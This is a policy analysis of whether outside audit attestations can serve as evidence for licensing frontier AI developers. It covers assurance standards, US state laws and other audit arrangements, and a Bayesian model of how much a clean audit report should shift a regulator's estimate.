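# Third-party audit attestations as evidence for licensing frontier AI developers

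## What an audit attestation says and what a license would ask of it

An audit attestation is a signed conclusion by an outside practitioner about whether a subject meets stated criteria. The practitioner is usually an accountant, but the subject can be something other than accounts, such as greenhouse gas figures, compliance with a statute, or a company's computer security. Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, are newer candidates. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) proposed in *Frontier AI Auditing* that outside experts with access to confidential information verify these developers' safety and security claims and evaluate their practices against relevant standards. They argue that publication alone cannot show whether a developer keeps its word, because many of the details that matter are legitimately secret and take expertise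 to interpret.

Governments might also use the same reports for a more demanding task, deciding whether a developer may train a model, release it, or use federal land, public power or controlled chips. The authority making that decision needs evidence about the developer and may lack the staff to collect it. It may therefore be tempted to rely on a clean report, meaning one whose conclusion is favorable and carries no reservation. How far it can rely on such a report depends first on what practitioners mean by their terms, which have more exact and much narrower meanings than in everyday use.

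Two bodies define most of those terms. The International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board publishes *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2013), the main international text for assurance work on anything other than historical financial information. In the United States, the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) issues its own attestation standards. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the federal government, incorporates the AICPA standards into its rules for government audits in *Standards for Attestation Engagements and Reviews of Financial Statements*.

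### Three parties and four ingredients

Suppose a developer claims, "We store our model weights as our framework says." The weights are the numerical parameters of a trained model, and anyone who copies them has the model. The framework is the developer's published document on how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks. In this example, the developer promises in the framework that the weights will stay on company servers, that two named people will approve every export, and that the security team will review the access list each quarter.

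Under the IAASB's rules, any engagement of this kind has at least three parties. The developer is the responsible party, accountable for the weights, and in this case it also makes the claim. The practitioner tests the claim. The intended user, here the licensing authority, uses the result to make a decision. The practitioner cannot also be an intended user, and the developer can be one of the users but not the only one. The rules otherwise allow many arrangements. In many engagements the developer measures its own conduct, writes the claim and hires the practitioner, but a legislature or the licensing authority could hire the practitioner instead.

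The example contains all four ingredients. The subject matter is what the company does with its weights. The criteria are the three promises in the framework. The evidence might include export logs, server settings, interviews and a visit to the data center. The conclusion is the practitioner's signed sentence about whether the claim holds. In an attestation in the IAASB's strict sense, someone other than the practitioner, usually the developer, has already compared the conduct with the criteria. The practitioner then looks for a misstatement, which is any gap, including an omission, between the claim and what a proper comparison would have found. If the practitioner does the comparing, the IAASB calls the work a direct engagement. Brundage and colleagues want frontier AI auditors to do both kinds of work, which seems right because a developer that writes the claim also chooses what to leave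 out.

The criteria must be suitable before the work starts. The IAASB asks that they be relevant, complete, reliable, neutral, understandable and available to the intended users. Its example is customer satisfaction, which one company might measure by complaints resolved and another by repeat purchases, with different results for the same customers. "Two named people approve every export" passes fairly easily, but "We apply strong protections to our weights" probably does not, because two competent auditors could disagree about whether it had been met. The practitioner may then report only on the part of the subject that has suitable criteria, and may need to make clear that the report does not cover the rest. A developer with a vague framework could therefore receive a clean report that covers only the small part of the framework that is precise.

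The developer also needs grounds for its claim before anyone audits it. The Journal of Accountancy's *New possibilities when performing attestation services* (2022) gives the example of a fictional day care center that advertises three carers for every eight small children, where the law requires two for every ten. Parents and regulators ask for proof. The center cannot obtain an opinion on its claim because its management has no reasonable basis for making it, and the accountant's future work cannot provide that basis. A developer that does not track who copies its weights would be in the same position.

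### Limited and reasonable assurance

Practitioners offer two levels of assurance. For reasonable assurance, the practitioner does enough work to reduce the risk of a wrong conclusion to an acceptably low level, then gives a positive opinion that the company stored its weights in accordance with its framework, in all material respects. For limited assurance, the practitioner does less work, accepts more risk, and states the conclusion in negative form, saying that "nothing has come to our attention that causes us to believe" that the company did otherwise. The AICPA calls the first service an examination and the second a review.

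Reasonable assurance takes much more work than limited assurance. For limited assurance on the weights claim, a practitioner might interview the security team and check whether the number of exports roughly matches the number of approvals. For reasonable assurance, the practitioner would also need to understand the controls, confirm that they exist by some means other than asking the staff responsible, and usually test them, say by tracing a sample of exports back to the two signatures. The IAASB requires every limited-assurance report to state that its level of assurance is substantially lower than in reasonable assurance. Limited assurance can range from just above inconsequential to just below reasonable. The IAASB adds that where a wrong conclusion would have serious enough consequences for users, only reasonable assurance may be meaningful to them. The theft of a frontier model looks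 like such a case. GAO also notes that auditors who perform a review do not do enough work to develop findings or recommendations, which is a further drawback for a licensing authority.

Even reasonable assurance is not certainty. Practitioners test selectively and rely on judgment, and most of their evidence is persuasive rather than conclusive. They may accept records as genuine unless they have reason to doubt them, and they ask management to confirm in writing that it has provided all relevant information. The IAASB holds that the level of assurance cannot ordinarily be quantified for either grade, so an authority cannot read "reasonable" as 95 percent or any other figure. For frontier AI, Brundage and colleagues propose a separate four-step scale, the AI Assurance Levels.

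The AICPA is revising its standards but keeping the two grades. Its Auditing Standards Board published a draft in February 2026 and conforming amendments in March. If the board adopts them, they will apply to engagements that begin on or after June 15, 2029, with earlier use permitted, according to the Journal of Accountancy's *Proposed attestation changes*. The AICPA's *Summary of comments on proposed SSAEs on attest and sustainability* (2026) records 23 responses by the June 30 deadline. Until 2029, most American audits of a frontier developer would run under the existing text. The changes to reviews matter most for a licensing authority. According to the Journal of Accountancy's *Proposed revisions to examination and review engagements in the attestation standards*, the draft reaffirms that questioning staff is not enough by itself. Where the subject is not numerical, as with most of the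 weights claim, the practitioner must add other procedures. The draft would also let a practitioner qualify or disclaim a review conclusion when evidence is missing, which the international standard already allows.

### Kinds of conclusion, and what counts as material

Under the international standard a practitioner can reach four conclusions. The wording in the right-hand column is invented for the weights claim.

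| Conclusion | When the practitioner gives it | How it might read |
|---|---|---|
| Clean ("unmodified") | The claim holds in all material respects | "In our opinion, the company's statement is fairly stated." |
| Qualified | A material error or gap in the evidence, but a contained one | "Except for exports from one research cluster in March, the statement is fairly stated." |
| Adverse | A material error that runs through the whole claim | "The statement does not fairly present how the company stored its weights." |
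| Disclaimer | A gap in the evidence that runs through the whole claim | "We could not obtain enough evidence and express no conclusion." |

This scheme could mislead an authority that looks only for the word "clean" in two ways. First, if the terms of the engagement tie the conclusion to the developer's own statement, the practitioner can give an unqualified conclusion on a statement that reads "we followed the framework except on three occasions, listed below," because the statement is accurate. The IAASB requires a paragraph that draws attention to the failures, but the conclusion stays favorable. Second, the client's restrictions may mean that no report appears. A practitioner who expects them to lead to a disclaimer must normally refuse the engagement, and one who meets them later may resign. An authority that reads only finished reports would not learn of the refusal or resignation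 unless a rule required the practitioner or the developer to disclose it.

All four conclusions depend on materiality. An error is material if it could reasonably be expected to influence the decisions users make based on the claim. The threshold is the same for limited and reasonable assurance because it is set by users' needs rather than by how thoroughly the practitioner checked. Judging materiality involves considering the error's size and nature, whether it was intentional, and how serious the consequences of non-compliance would be. The IAASB gives the example of an entity that complies with nine provisions of a law but breaks the tenth, and leaves it to professional judgment whether the entity complied with the law as a whole.

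For model weights, the number of deviations is a poor measure of their severity. One unapproved export among 4,000 is a tiny error rate, but if that export was a full copy of the model, it exposed everything the framework was meant to protect. Whether the auditor treats it as material depends partly on who the report is for. Auditors ordinarily consider the common needs of users as a group rather than the special needs of any one user, unless the engagement was designed for that user. A licensing authority that wants a single lost copy to be treated as material should therefore have itself named as an intended user and have that threshold written into the criteria.

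### Documents that resemble an attestation

Developers can show an authority several other documents with an outsider's name on them, and each would deal with the weights claim differently.

A capability evaluation measures what a model can do, such as whether it gives substantial help to someone building a biological weapon. An evaluator could do this without learning anything about where the model's weights are. Some evaluation work comes close to attestation. The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), from an industry body of AI developers, describes "confirmatory" assessments, in which outsiders rerun a developer's tests or check whether its evidence supports its safety conclusions. These assessments mostly lack agreed criteria. The Forum acknowledges that no technical standards exist for frontier capability evaluations, which makes results hard to compare.

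In a penetration test, hired attackers try to steal the weights. If they succeed, the authority learns of an important weakness. If they fail, it learns only that one team, with a given budget and rules, did not get in. Neither result settles whether the company follows its framework, because a company can follow its framework fully and still have weights that are easy to steal. A practitioner could well use the test as evidence, though.

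A certificate records that a body has checked a company against a published standard, and it is often valid for a term of years. If the standard is unrelated to the developer's framework, the certificate could be valid even though the developer's claim about its model weights is false. Certificates also tend to give the verdict without the reasoning. Under the IAASB's rules, practitioners may use a seal or symbol only if a written report is readily available with it. A SOC 2 report, in which an accountant reports on a service company's security controls, is an attestation, not a certificate.

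The most similar type of report is the agreed-upon-procedures report. The client and the practitioner agree on a list of checks, and the practitioner performs them and reports the findings without giving an opinion: "we compared 40 exports with the approval log; 39 had two signatures and one had one." *AT Section 201*, from the PCAOB, the US overseer of company auditors, prohibits even negative assurance and restricts the report to the parties who agreed on the checks. According to the Journal of Accountancy, the AICPA now also permits reports for general use. An authority with its own security engineers might prefer such a report, since it could choose the checks and draw its own conclusion. An authority without them would find a result like 39 out of 40 hard to interpret.

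### What a license is

Under a licensing regime, operating without a license is unlawful, and the authority can refuse a license, attach conditions to it, suspend it or revoke it. Registration is much less demanding. The developer files its name and certain facts and may then proceed, and the authority can punish a missing or false filing but does not judge whether the developer ought to operate. A developer that breaks a voluntary commitment risks harm to its reputation and perhaps a lawsuit over deceptive statements, but not the loss of its permission to operate. These categories can overlap. A registration that the authority can cancel on safety grounds is effectively a license, and a voluntary commitment becomes binding once a government writes it into a lease.

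An audit report has to be stronger evidence for a license than for a registry. In a registry, the report is one more disclosure, and readers can discount it as they like. Under a license, an authority has to approve or refuse the developer, and a wrong decision either lets an unsafe developer proceed or stops a safe one.

The evidence an authority needs also depends on what the license controls. Before training, there is no model to test, so the evidence has to concern the company's security, its plans and its record of following its framework. Before release, the model can be examined, and the authority needs to know that the audited version is the one being released. When the license controls access to public inputs, the government acts as landlord, supplier or export controller. If it refuses, the developer may only move to private land or another power company, while a grant may commit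 the government for as long as a data center stands.

### The authority's question and the auditor's answer

A licensing authority wants to know whether a developer is safe enough now and will remain so until the license ends. A practitioner can tell it whether the items examined met specified criteria over a specified period. The two differ in what is assessed, the standard applied and the time covered.

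Deciding whether a developer is "safe enough" requires a judgment about acceptable risk, which the audit criteria may not include. If the framework allowed every engineer to keep the model weights on a laptop, a company that did so would still deserve a clean report. The licensing authority can partly address this problem by setting the criteria itself.

The phrase "this developer" covers more than the items the auditor examined. The claim about the weights does not cover what the model can do, how staff use it inside the company, or who can overrule the safety team. Brundage and colleagues warn of "abstraction errors," which means treating an assessment of one component as an assessment of the whole organization's risk. They would have auditors examine models, computing hardware and governance together. That would help, but the audit would be larger and slower and would require more judgment.

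The hardest problem is that an attestation covers a past period while a license covers a future one, and better auditing of the past does not fix this. The IAASB suggests that a report on internal controls may need to warn readers that past effectiveness is not relevant to future periods, since conditions change and compliance can deteriorate. Practitioners must respond if they learn after signing of facts that would have changed their report, but they have no duty to look for such facts. For frontier AI, Brundage and colleagues expect that a correct conclusion may become misleading in some respects within days or weeks, and they want findings to lapse automatically when their assumptions no longer hold. If an auditor examines the period from January to June and signs in September, and the authority grants a five-year license in December, the newest evidence in the report will be five and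 a half years old when the license expires.

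## Where audit reports enter laws, bills and voluntary commitments

By December 2026 Illinois had made annual outside audits mandatory for the largest frontier developers. California and New York had each considered the same requirement and dropped it, and six companies had promised the White House that they would hire auditors by the end of the year. None of these arrangements requires a developer to get a clean report before training or releasing a model. They differ considerably in what auditors must examine and how much of the results public authorities receive. A legislature that based a license on one of them would start with that arrangement's audit scope and reporting rules.

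### What an Illinois auditor has to examine

Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) passed the state House 110 to 0 and the Senate 52 to 5 (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*, 2026). Governor JB Pritzker signed it on July 6, 2026, making Illinois the first state to require third-party audits of AI models (DLA Piper, 2026). The Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, but the audit requirement starts a year later. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* estimates that this leaves roughly a year and a half from the bill's passage to build auditing expertise.

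The duty applies to "large frontier developers," which are companies that train a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. A company that meets only the computing threshold must still publish a short report with each new model and tell the state about critical safety incidents, but it doesn't need an auditor. Revenue is a fair guide to whether a company can afford an audit, but it is only weakly related to how dangerous the company's models are. A laboratory with billions of dollars from investors and few customers would be exempt from the audit, however capable its models.

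The auditor examines "compliance with the requirements of this Section," meaning Section 10 of the Act. Section 10 requires a large developer to write, publish and comply with a safety framework and review it every year. The developer must also publish a transparency report with each new model, send the state regular summaries of the risks from its internal use of its models, and avoid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Because the developer must comply with its framework, the auditor has to examine its conduct as well as its documents. The framework must cover how the developer protects unreleased model weights, so if it promised that two named people would approve every export of those weights, the audit would cover that promise.

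Other duties fall outside Section 10, including reporting critical safety incidents within 72 hours and protecting whistleblowers. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026), a summary from the law firm Skadden, describes the audit as covering the Act's obligations in general, but the enacted wording is narrower. A developer could report an incident a month late and still receive a clean audit report. An auditor might pick up the delay indirectly, though, because the framework has to describe how the developer identifies and responds to incidents.

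The theft of a model's weights counts as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or bodily injury, so a developer has no duty to report a theft that has not yet caused such harm. An auditor who tests whether the developer keeps the commitments about weights in its framework might well discover the theft. Apart from a whistleblower, the annual audit may therefore be the state's best chance of learning about it.

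The weakest part of the scheme is the audit criteria, because the developer writes most of them itself. The Illinois Act lists ten topics that a framework must address, including capability thresholds, mitigations, cybersecurity and internal governance. The developer must describe its approach to each, but the Act sets no minimum standard for that approach. The developer can also revise the criteria at any time, as long as it publishes the change and a justification within 30 days. A developer with a modest framework will therefore find it easier to pass the audit than one with an ambitious framework.

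The Act's timing also creates a small problem, because the duties to have a framework and to have it audited both begin on January 1, 2028. The Act sets no deadline for finishing the first audit, but an auditor who started that day would have no past compliance with Illinois law to test. The affected companies should have earlier records, because California already requires them to publish frameworks, but Illinois audit reports may not cover a full year until 2029.

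### Who may do the audit, and on what terms

The developer picks the auditor. The auditor must follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices" and have demonstrated competence, including experience employing or contracting with people who have technical expertise in frontier model safety. An accounting firm could meet this test by bringing in specialists. The Act does not assign any public body to check competence in advance, or to approve or disqualify firms. The reference to auditing standards is less specific than it sounds, because accountants normally use that phrase for audits of financial statements, and frontier AI safety has no equivalent text. The Act also does not specify whether audits must provide limited or reasonable assurance. Two Illinois reports could therefore rest on very different amounts of work, and a reader would have to compare the methods they describe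 to find out.

To keep the audit independent, the auditor and the developer may not have a financial interest in each other. The developer may pay for the audit, but the fee may not depend on the result. These rules would stop an auditor from owning shares in the developer and a developer from offering a bonus for a favorable opinion. They do not clearly stop the auditor from selling the developer consulting services, and a developer that dislikes this year's report can hire a different auditor next year. The report must at least describe how the auditor manages conflicts of interest and list any that the people who worked on the audit have.

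The developer has to give the auditor all materials "reasonably necessary" for the work, including unredacted versions of everything it has published under the Act. It may impose security rules, such as requiring review on its own premises and limiting note-taking and the copying or removal of documents. Some of these rules are sensible, since an auditor's laptop full of security details would be a good target for thieves. But they can also make the auditor's work harder to check later. If the auditor could not keep copies of the export logs, for example, a second inspector would have to go back to the developer to see them.

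The report must contain more than a verdict of "clean". The auditor must state whether the developer has "substantially complied", describe and explain each material deviation, and recommend improvements. The auditor must also assess the developer's internal controls in detail, including whether the senior staff responsible for compliance have real authority. The report must describe the method and the kind of information reviewed, name the personnel, and carry the lead auditor's signature.

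A licensing authority would find the list of deviations more useful than the overall conclusion. The Act does not define substantial compliance, so an auditor could reasonably conclude that a company substantially complied even if it once exported a full model without approval. The auditor should still report that export as a material deviation, so an authority that read the full report would see it.

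### Which version reaches the state

The developer must keep the unredacted report for as long as a frontier model is deployed, plus five years. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a high-level summary and a redacted copy. It must also send the redacted copy to the attorney general and to the Illinois Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security, which administers the Act. The developer decides what to redact, but only to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It must describe the character of each redaction and the reason for it, as far as secrecy allows.

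If the agency or the attorney general asks for the report, the developer must grant access, but again to a report "with redactions." Elsewhere in the Act, the Illinois General Assembly exempted unredacted audit reports and auditors' working papers held by the state from freedom-of-information requests. Legislators evidently expected the state to hold such documents sometimes, perhaps after a lawsuit or because a developer volunteers them, but they did not give it a routine right to demand them.

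Redaction seriously limits the report's value as evidence. In an audit of weight security, the most informative page would explain how someone could have copied the model, and the developer would have the best grounds for removing that page. The state would then know that the auditor found a material deviation in cybersecurity, but not whether it was a late quarterly review or a flaw that could have let someone copy the model.

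An unfavorable report has no automatic consequence. The attorney general can sue a developer that fails to have an audit, fails to publish a required document, makes a false statement or breaks its own framework. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. For a company that barely meets the revenue test, $1 million is 0.2 percent of a year's revenue. A report that describes a breach of the framework would help the attorney general bring a case. A finding that internal controls are weak would not justify a penalty unless the weakness had led to one of the listed violations.

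### The Illinois filing requirement is a registration

Read alone, one provision of the Act resembles a licensing requirement. From the start of 2027, a large frontier developer may not build, release or run a frontier model in Illinois unless it has an up-to-date disclosure statement on file and has paid a fee.

The statement, however, need only identify the company, its offices, its principal owners and three contact people. The developer renews it every year, and also when ownership of the model changes or the information becomes materially out of date. This is a registration under the definitions used earlier, because the Illinois General Assembly gave the agency no power to refuse a complete and truthful statement, attach safety conditions to it or suspend it. A developer that fails to file, or does not correct false information, faces a penalty of $1,000 a day.

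A developer does not need a clean audit to file its statement. The filing duty begins a year before the audit duty, and the list of required contents does not mention the audit. Because the statement must contain "all the information required by the Agency," the agency could perhaps ask each developer to state whether its latest auditor found substantial compliance. But a developer that truthfully answered "no" would still have filed a valid statement and could go on operating.

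To turn this into a license, legislators would have to amend the Act to let the agency reject or suspend a filing based on the audit. The amendment would be short, but the agency would then need the unredacted report, staff who could understand it, and criteria written by someone other than the developer. The current Act provides none of these.

### How California and New York dropped the audit

California's SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required third-party audits of developers' safeguards. Newsom then convened a working group on frontier models, which recommended third-party assessments, and legislators tried again with a narrower bill, SB 53. A July 2025 analysis for the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's hearing on *SB 53* (2025) set out amendments that would have required annual audits of developers' compliance with their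 own safety protocols from 2030. Committee staff said the late start would give the young auditing industry time to grow.

The duty stayed in the bill for less than two months. By September 11, legislators had removed it "to address opposition concerns," according to a second analysis from the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. Their other changes included raising the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million and cutting the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. The Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress still opposed the bill, while Anthropic supported it. Newsom signed the California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025) on September 29.

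On outside assessment, the California law requires only disclosure. A large developer must describe in its framework how it uses third parties to assess catastrophic risks and mitigations, and must summarize in its transparency reports the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. A developer that used none could apparently comply by saying so. An authority would learn from these disclosures whether outside evaluators were involved, but would have no right to a signed conclusion from them.

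New York followed a similar course. The first version of its RAISE Act, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), required an annual independent audit, and much of the Illinois audit clause repeats its wording. Legislators removed the audit requirement before passage. MultiState's *New York Governor Must Decide Fate of AI Safety Bill* reports that the requirement had raised concerns about cost and effectiveness. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final text on March 27, 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), and it takes effect on January 1, 2027. The final version, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, requires no audit but has a filing requirement much like the one in Illinois, with renewal every two years.

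The abandoned New York draft was in some ways a better basis for a license than the Illinois Act. The attorney general could have seen the unredacted audit report on request. A developer's safety protocol would have had to state its requirements in enough detail for a third party to "readily ascertain" whether the developer had followed them, which would have directly addressed the problem of vague criteria. Penalties could have reached 5 percent of the cost of the computing used to train the developer's frontier models ($50 million on $1 billion of computing) for a first violation, and 15 percent for later ones.

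The draft also prohibited a large developer from releasing a model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Because the audit covered every requirement of the same section, the auditor would have had to assess compliance with that prohibition too. That assessment would have been much more relevant to a licensing decision than a check on whether a company followed its own rules, but very hard to make, because the draft supplied no standard for deciding when a risk was unreasonable.

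Some New York legislators are still trying to add annual "third party verification" to the RAISE Act, through a bill introduced in May 2026 (New York State Senate, 2026). The verifier would report on whether the developer had complied with its framework and where the framework was too unclear to assess. It would also check whether the developer's redactions were lawful and whether its public statements were inconsistent with the findings. The verifier, not the developer, would publish the summary. The state office that administers the RAISE Act, or the attorney general, could inspect the full report on request.

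Until 2029, developers could choose any verifier that had no financial stake. After that, they could choose only one that the state office had accredited. The office could revoke accreditation, set minimum levels of access and temporarily bar a verifier's employees from taking jobs with frontier developers. These provisions would fix several of the gaps in Illinois. But the developer would still write the framework and choose its verifier from the accredited list, and no permission would depend on the result.

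### External evaluation under the European code

The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) is voluntary, but companies that sign it can use it to show that they comply with binding duties under the EU's AI Act. Signatories commit to having independent external evaluators test models that pose what the Act calls systemic risk, in addition to their own testing. A signatory can skip the external evaluation if it has searched for qualified evaluators and found none, or if the model is similarly safe to one already assessed.

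The EU code of practice requires signatories to commission capability evaluations, so it does not produce an opinion on whether a company kept its promises about matters such as the security of its weights. But it gives a public authority evidence by the time a model is released, whereas under the Illinois arrangement the evidence can arrive up to a year later. Signatories send the European Commission's AI Office a report on each model, including the external evaluators' available reports, subject to confidentiality obligations. Companies do not need the Commission's approval to release a model, but under the AI Act the Commission can later order them to restrict, withdraw or recall it.

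### The White House accord

The most concrete commitment to outside audits at the federal level is voluntary. On September 29, 2026, the White House released an accord with SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic. According to the summary by Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, the companies are to watch for risks, set up internal controls and have outside auditors or evaluators check that those controls work. An independent board committee at each company is to oversee the findings and the response.

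The accord set no deadlines, but the administration's AI task force agreed on some with the companies on December 3. According to a White House statement reproduced in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post, each company has until December 31, 2026, to set up an internal team and engage an outside auditor "to monitor model safety." Minimum internal standards for the controls are due by January 31, 2027, and the companies "will aim" to have the board committee meet by the same day to review compliance. Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the pledges remain voluntary and that there is no deadline for the auditors to finish.

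Oddly, the companies are to hire auditors a month before the minimum standards are due, so an auditor may sign a contract without knowing which standards it will apply. This may be manageable, since auditors often help clients understand what an audit will involve, but an auditor that helped write the standards would be assessing a company against the auditor's own work. The board committees are also unlikely to have a finished audit by the end of January. The phrase "monitor model safety" could mean ongoing technical monitoring, a yearly attestation or something looser.

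Desai criticizes the accord for not defining who qualifies to carry out the assessments, what independence requires or how assessors should handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could then meet the same commitment with assessments of very different rigor. In one of Desai's examples, a firm helps design a developer's safety controls, agrees to a narrow scope and then issues a favorable report on them. Customers might read that report as an endorsement of the whole system. Desai would require minimum qualifications, disclosure of commercial relationships, defined criteria and independent review of the assessors' work, with accreditation where appropriate.

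Desai is the chief executive of Schellman, which sells accredited AI assurance and would probably gain business from stricter entry requirements. That is a reason to be cautious about the remedy, particularly accreditation, which can exclude capable newcomers as well as bad ones. The criticism does not depend on Desai's position. Illinois at least prohibits cross-ownership and fees that depend on the audit's result, but the December terms contain no comparable rule. An authority that received a clean report produced under the accord would have to investigate the auditor before giving the report much weight.

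### Federal approval and federal land

Federal legislation could change how useful the state audits are as evidence, because the Illinois Act lets a developer comply by following a federal law, regulation or guidance document that the state agency has designated as equivalent. To qualify, the federal text must require independent audits at least substantially equivalent to the Illinois ones, and those audits must cover the developer's risk assessments and its reporting of critical safety incidents. The incident-reporting condition is odd, because the Illinois audit does not directly cover such reporting. The voluntary accord would not clearly qualify, since it has no incident-reporting requirements and no audit rules to compare with those in Illinois.

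The MONITOR Act, a bill in Congress, would go further and create a true license by requiring approval before a model's release. An unfavorable audit could then stop a product, which would give the developer a much stronger reason to look for a lenient auditor. The authority would also need to see the evidence before the release date, and an annual audit like the one in Illinois would often arrive at the wrong time.

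The federal government has also tried to set conditions through leases of federal land. In an executive order of January 14, 2025, President Biden directed the Departments of Defense and Energy to find federal sites that companies could lease for frontier AI data centers. The companies would have had to meet security requirements and provide for evaluation of the national security implications of models developed there. With a lease, the government can write the criteria into the contract, require an attestation every year and name itself as the attestation's intended user without a new statute. Such an arrangement is also easy to undo, and President Trump revoked the order on July 23, 2025, in a new order meant to speed up permits for data centers.

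The table compares the main arrangements from the point of view of an authority that might want to rely on them.

| Arrangement | Duty | Who picks the auditor | Who sees the full report | Effect of a bad report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois Act | Annual audit from 2028 | Developer | Auditor and developer; the state receives a redacted copy | None automatic; the attorney general may sue over a violation it reveals |
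| California SB 53 | No audit; disclosure of outside evaluators' involvement | Developer, if it uses one | No right of access for the state | None specified |
| New York RAISE Act, final text | No audit; disclosure of outside evaluators' involvement | Developer, if it uses one | No right of access for the state | None specified |
| New York bill of May 2026 | Annual third-party verification | Developer; from 2029, only from accredited verifiers | Verifier and developer; the state on request | None automatic; the attorney general may sue over a violation it reveals |
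| EU Code of Practice | External evaluation of models with systemic risk, with exceptions | Developer | The AI Office receives available reports, subject to confidentiality | No automatic bar on release; the Commission may act under the AI Act |
| White House accord, December terms | Hire an external auditor by December 31, 2026 | Developer | Unspecified | No legal penalty; a board committee reviews compliance |

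## How much a clean report should change a regulator's estimate

A regulator that receives a clean report already has some opinion of the developer, based on the developer's record, public statements and perhaps earlier inspections. How far the report should shift that opinion depends on how often auditors would give a clean report to a developer that had broken its commitments. If they would nearly always do so, the report should barely change the regulator's opinion.

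Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability in light of new evidence, makes this exact. The rule is simplest in terms of odds, meaning the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false:

Odds of compliance after a clean report = odds before × (probability of a clean report if the developer complies ÷ probability of a clean report if it does not)

Statisticians call the fraction in brackets the likelihood ratio. A ratio of 1 leaves the estimate unchanged, and a ratio of 10 multiplies the odds by ten.

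### One auditor, one report

As a hypothetical example, suppose a regulator thinks a developer has a 70 percent chance of complying with its safety framework. Suppose also that auditors give a clean report to 95 percent of compliant developers and 30 percent of non-compliant ones. A clean report then multiplies the odds of compliance by the likelihood ratio, 95 ÷ 30, or about 3.2. The odds rise from 2.3 to 7.4, and the chance of compliance rises from 70 to 88 percent.

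Of 1,000 such developers, 700 comply, and 665 of those get a clean report. The other 300 do not comply, but 90 of them also get a clean report. So 665 of the 755 clean reports are correct.

Reducing the 30 percent rate at which auditors wrongly pass violators would strengthen a clean report most. If that rate fell to 10 percent, the estimate after a clean report would be 0.96. If it stayed at 30 percent but auditors never failed a compliant developer, the estimate would be only 0.89. If the lighter checks of limited assurance raised the rate to 50 percent, the estimate would be 0.82.

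The regulator's final estimate also depends on its starting estimate. With the original error rates, a clean report raises an estimate of 0.30 to 0.58 and an estimate of 0.90 to 0.97. A regulator could therefore reasonably license one developer and refuse another, even if their reports were identical.

### Three tries at a clean report

Now suppose the developer can hire three auditors and show the authority only a clean report. This is a form of auditor shopping, choosing or replacing an auditor to get a favorable result. Assume for now that the auditors' errors are independent, so that one auditor's mistake makes another's no more likely. A compliant developer almost certainly gets at least one clean report. A non-compliant developer fails all three audits with probability 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or 0.34, so it gets at least one clean report with probability 0.66. The likelihood ratio falls to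 about 1.5 and the authority's estimate to 0.78.

Extra audits are useful when the regulator sees all of them, so the harm comes from hiding the failures. Three clean reports out of three would justify an estimate of 0.99, while one clean report and two unfavorable ones would justify 0.04, even though the clean report might read the same in both cases.

The auditors' errors are probably not fully independent, though, because auditors who use the same methods on the same records will tend to miss the same breach. If all three always agreed, shopping would gain the developer nothing and the estimate would stay at 0.88. If they all agreed half the time and erred independently otherwise, it would be 0.83. But correlation also reduces the value of commissioning several audits openly. Three clean reports would then support an estimate of only 0.88 in the first case and 0.93 in the second.

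Deception is likely to cause correlated errors, because a developer that doctors its export logs can show the same logs to every auditor. Brundage and colleagues say that auditors can rule out materially significant deception only at AAL-4, the highest of their AI Assurance Levels, and that neither AAL-3 nor AAL-4 is feasible yet. A regulator that orders a second audit should therefore care more about using a different method or a separate source of data than about hiring a different firm.

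### From compliance to safety

These figures concern compliance, but the authority wants to know whether the developer is safe enough. Suppose a compliant developer is safe enough with probability 0.8 and a non-compliant one with probability 0.3. Before any report, the probability that the developer is safe enough is 0.70 × 0.8 + 0.30 × 0.3, or 0.65. The table repeats the calculation for other cases.

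| What the authority has | Chance of compliance | Chance of being safe enough |
|---|---|---|
| No report | 0.70 | 0.65 |
| Clean report from a single auditor | 0.88 | 0.74 |
| Clean report after up to three hidden tries, independent errors | 0.78 | 0.69 |
| Certainty that the developer complies | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| Unfavorable report from a single auditor | 0.14 | 0.37 |

A clean report raises the estimate of safety by nine percentage points, or by four if the developer could shop for an auditor. Even a perfect audit against the same framework could not raise the estimate above 0.80, so an authority that wanted 0.90 would have to change the criteria or gather other evidence. If following the framework made no difference to safety, a clean report would provide no information about safety.

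The example simplifies by treating compliance as yes or no, when a developer may keep its promises about exports and break those about testing. The IAASB allows a practitioner to give separate conclusions on different aspects, each at its own level of assurance, and an authority could then weigh each one individually. The example also assumes that the report bears on safety only through compliance. A clean report would be somewhat stronger evidence of safety if an auditor who noticed a danger outside the criteria might hesitate to sign, and weaker if the developer neglected whatever the auditor did not check. The prospect of an audit may also persuade developers to comply. This benefit raises the 0.70, but does not make the report better evidence.

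### The audit risk model

Financial auditors have their own formula for the chance of missing something:

Audit risk = inherent risk × control risk × detection risk

The PCAOB's *AS 1101* (2010) defines three kinds of risk. Inherent risk is the chance of a material error before considering any of the company's controls. Control risk is the chance that those controls fail to prevent the error or catch it in time. Detection risk is the chance that the auditor's procedures also miss it. Auditors can control only detection risk, so they need to do more work for a riskier client.

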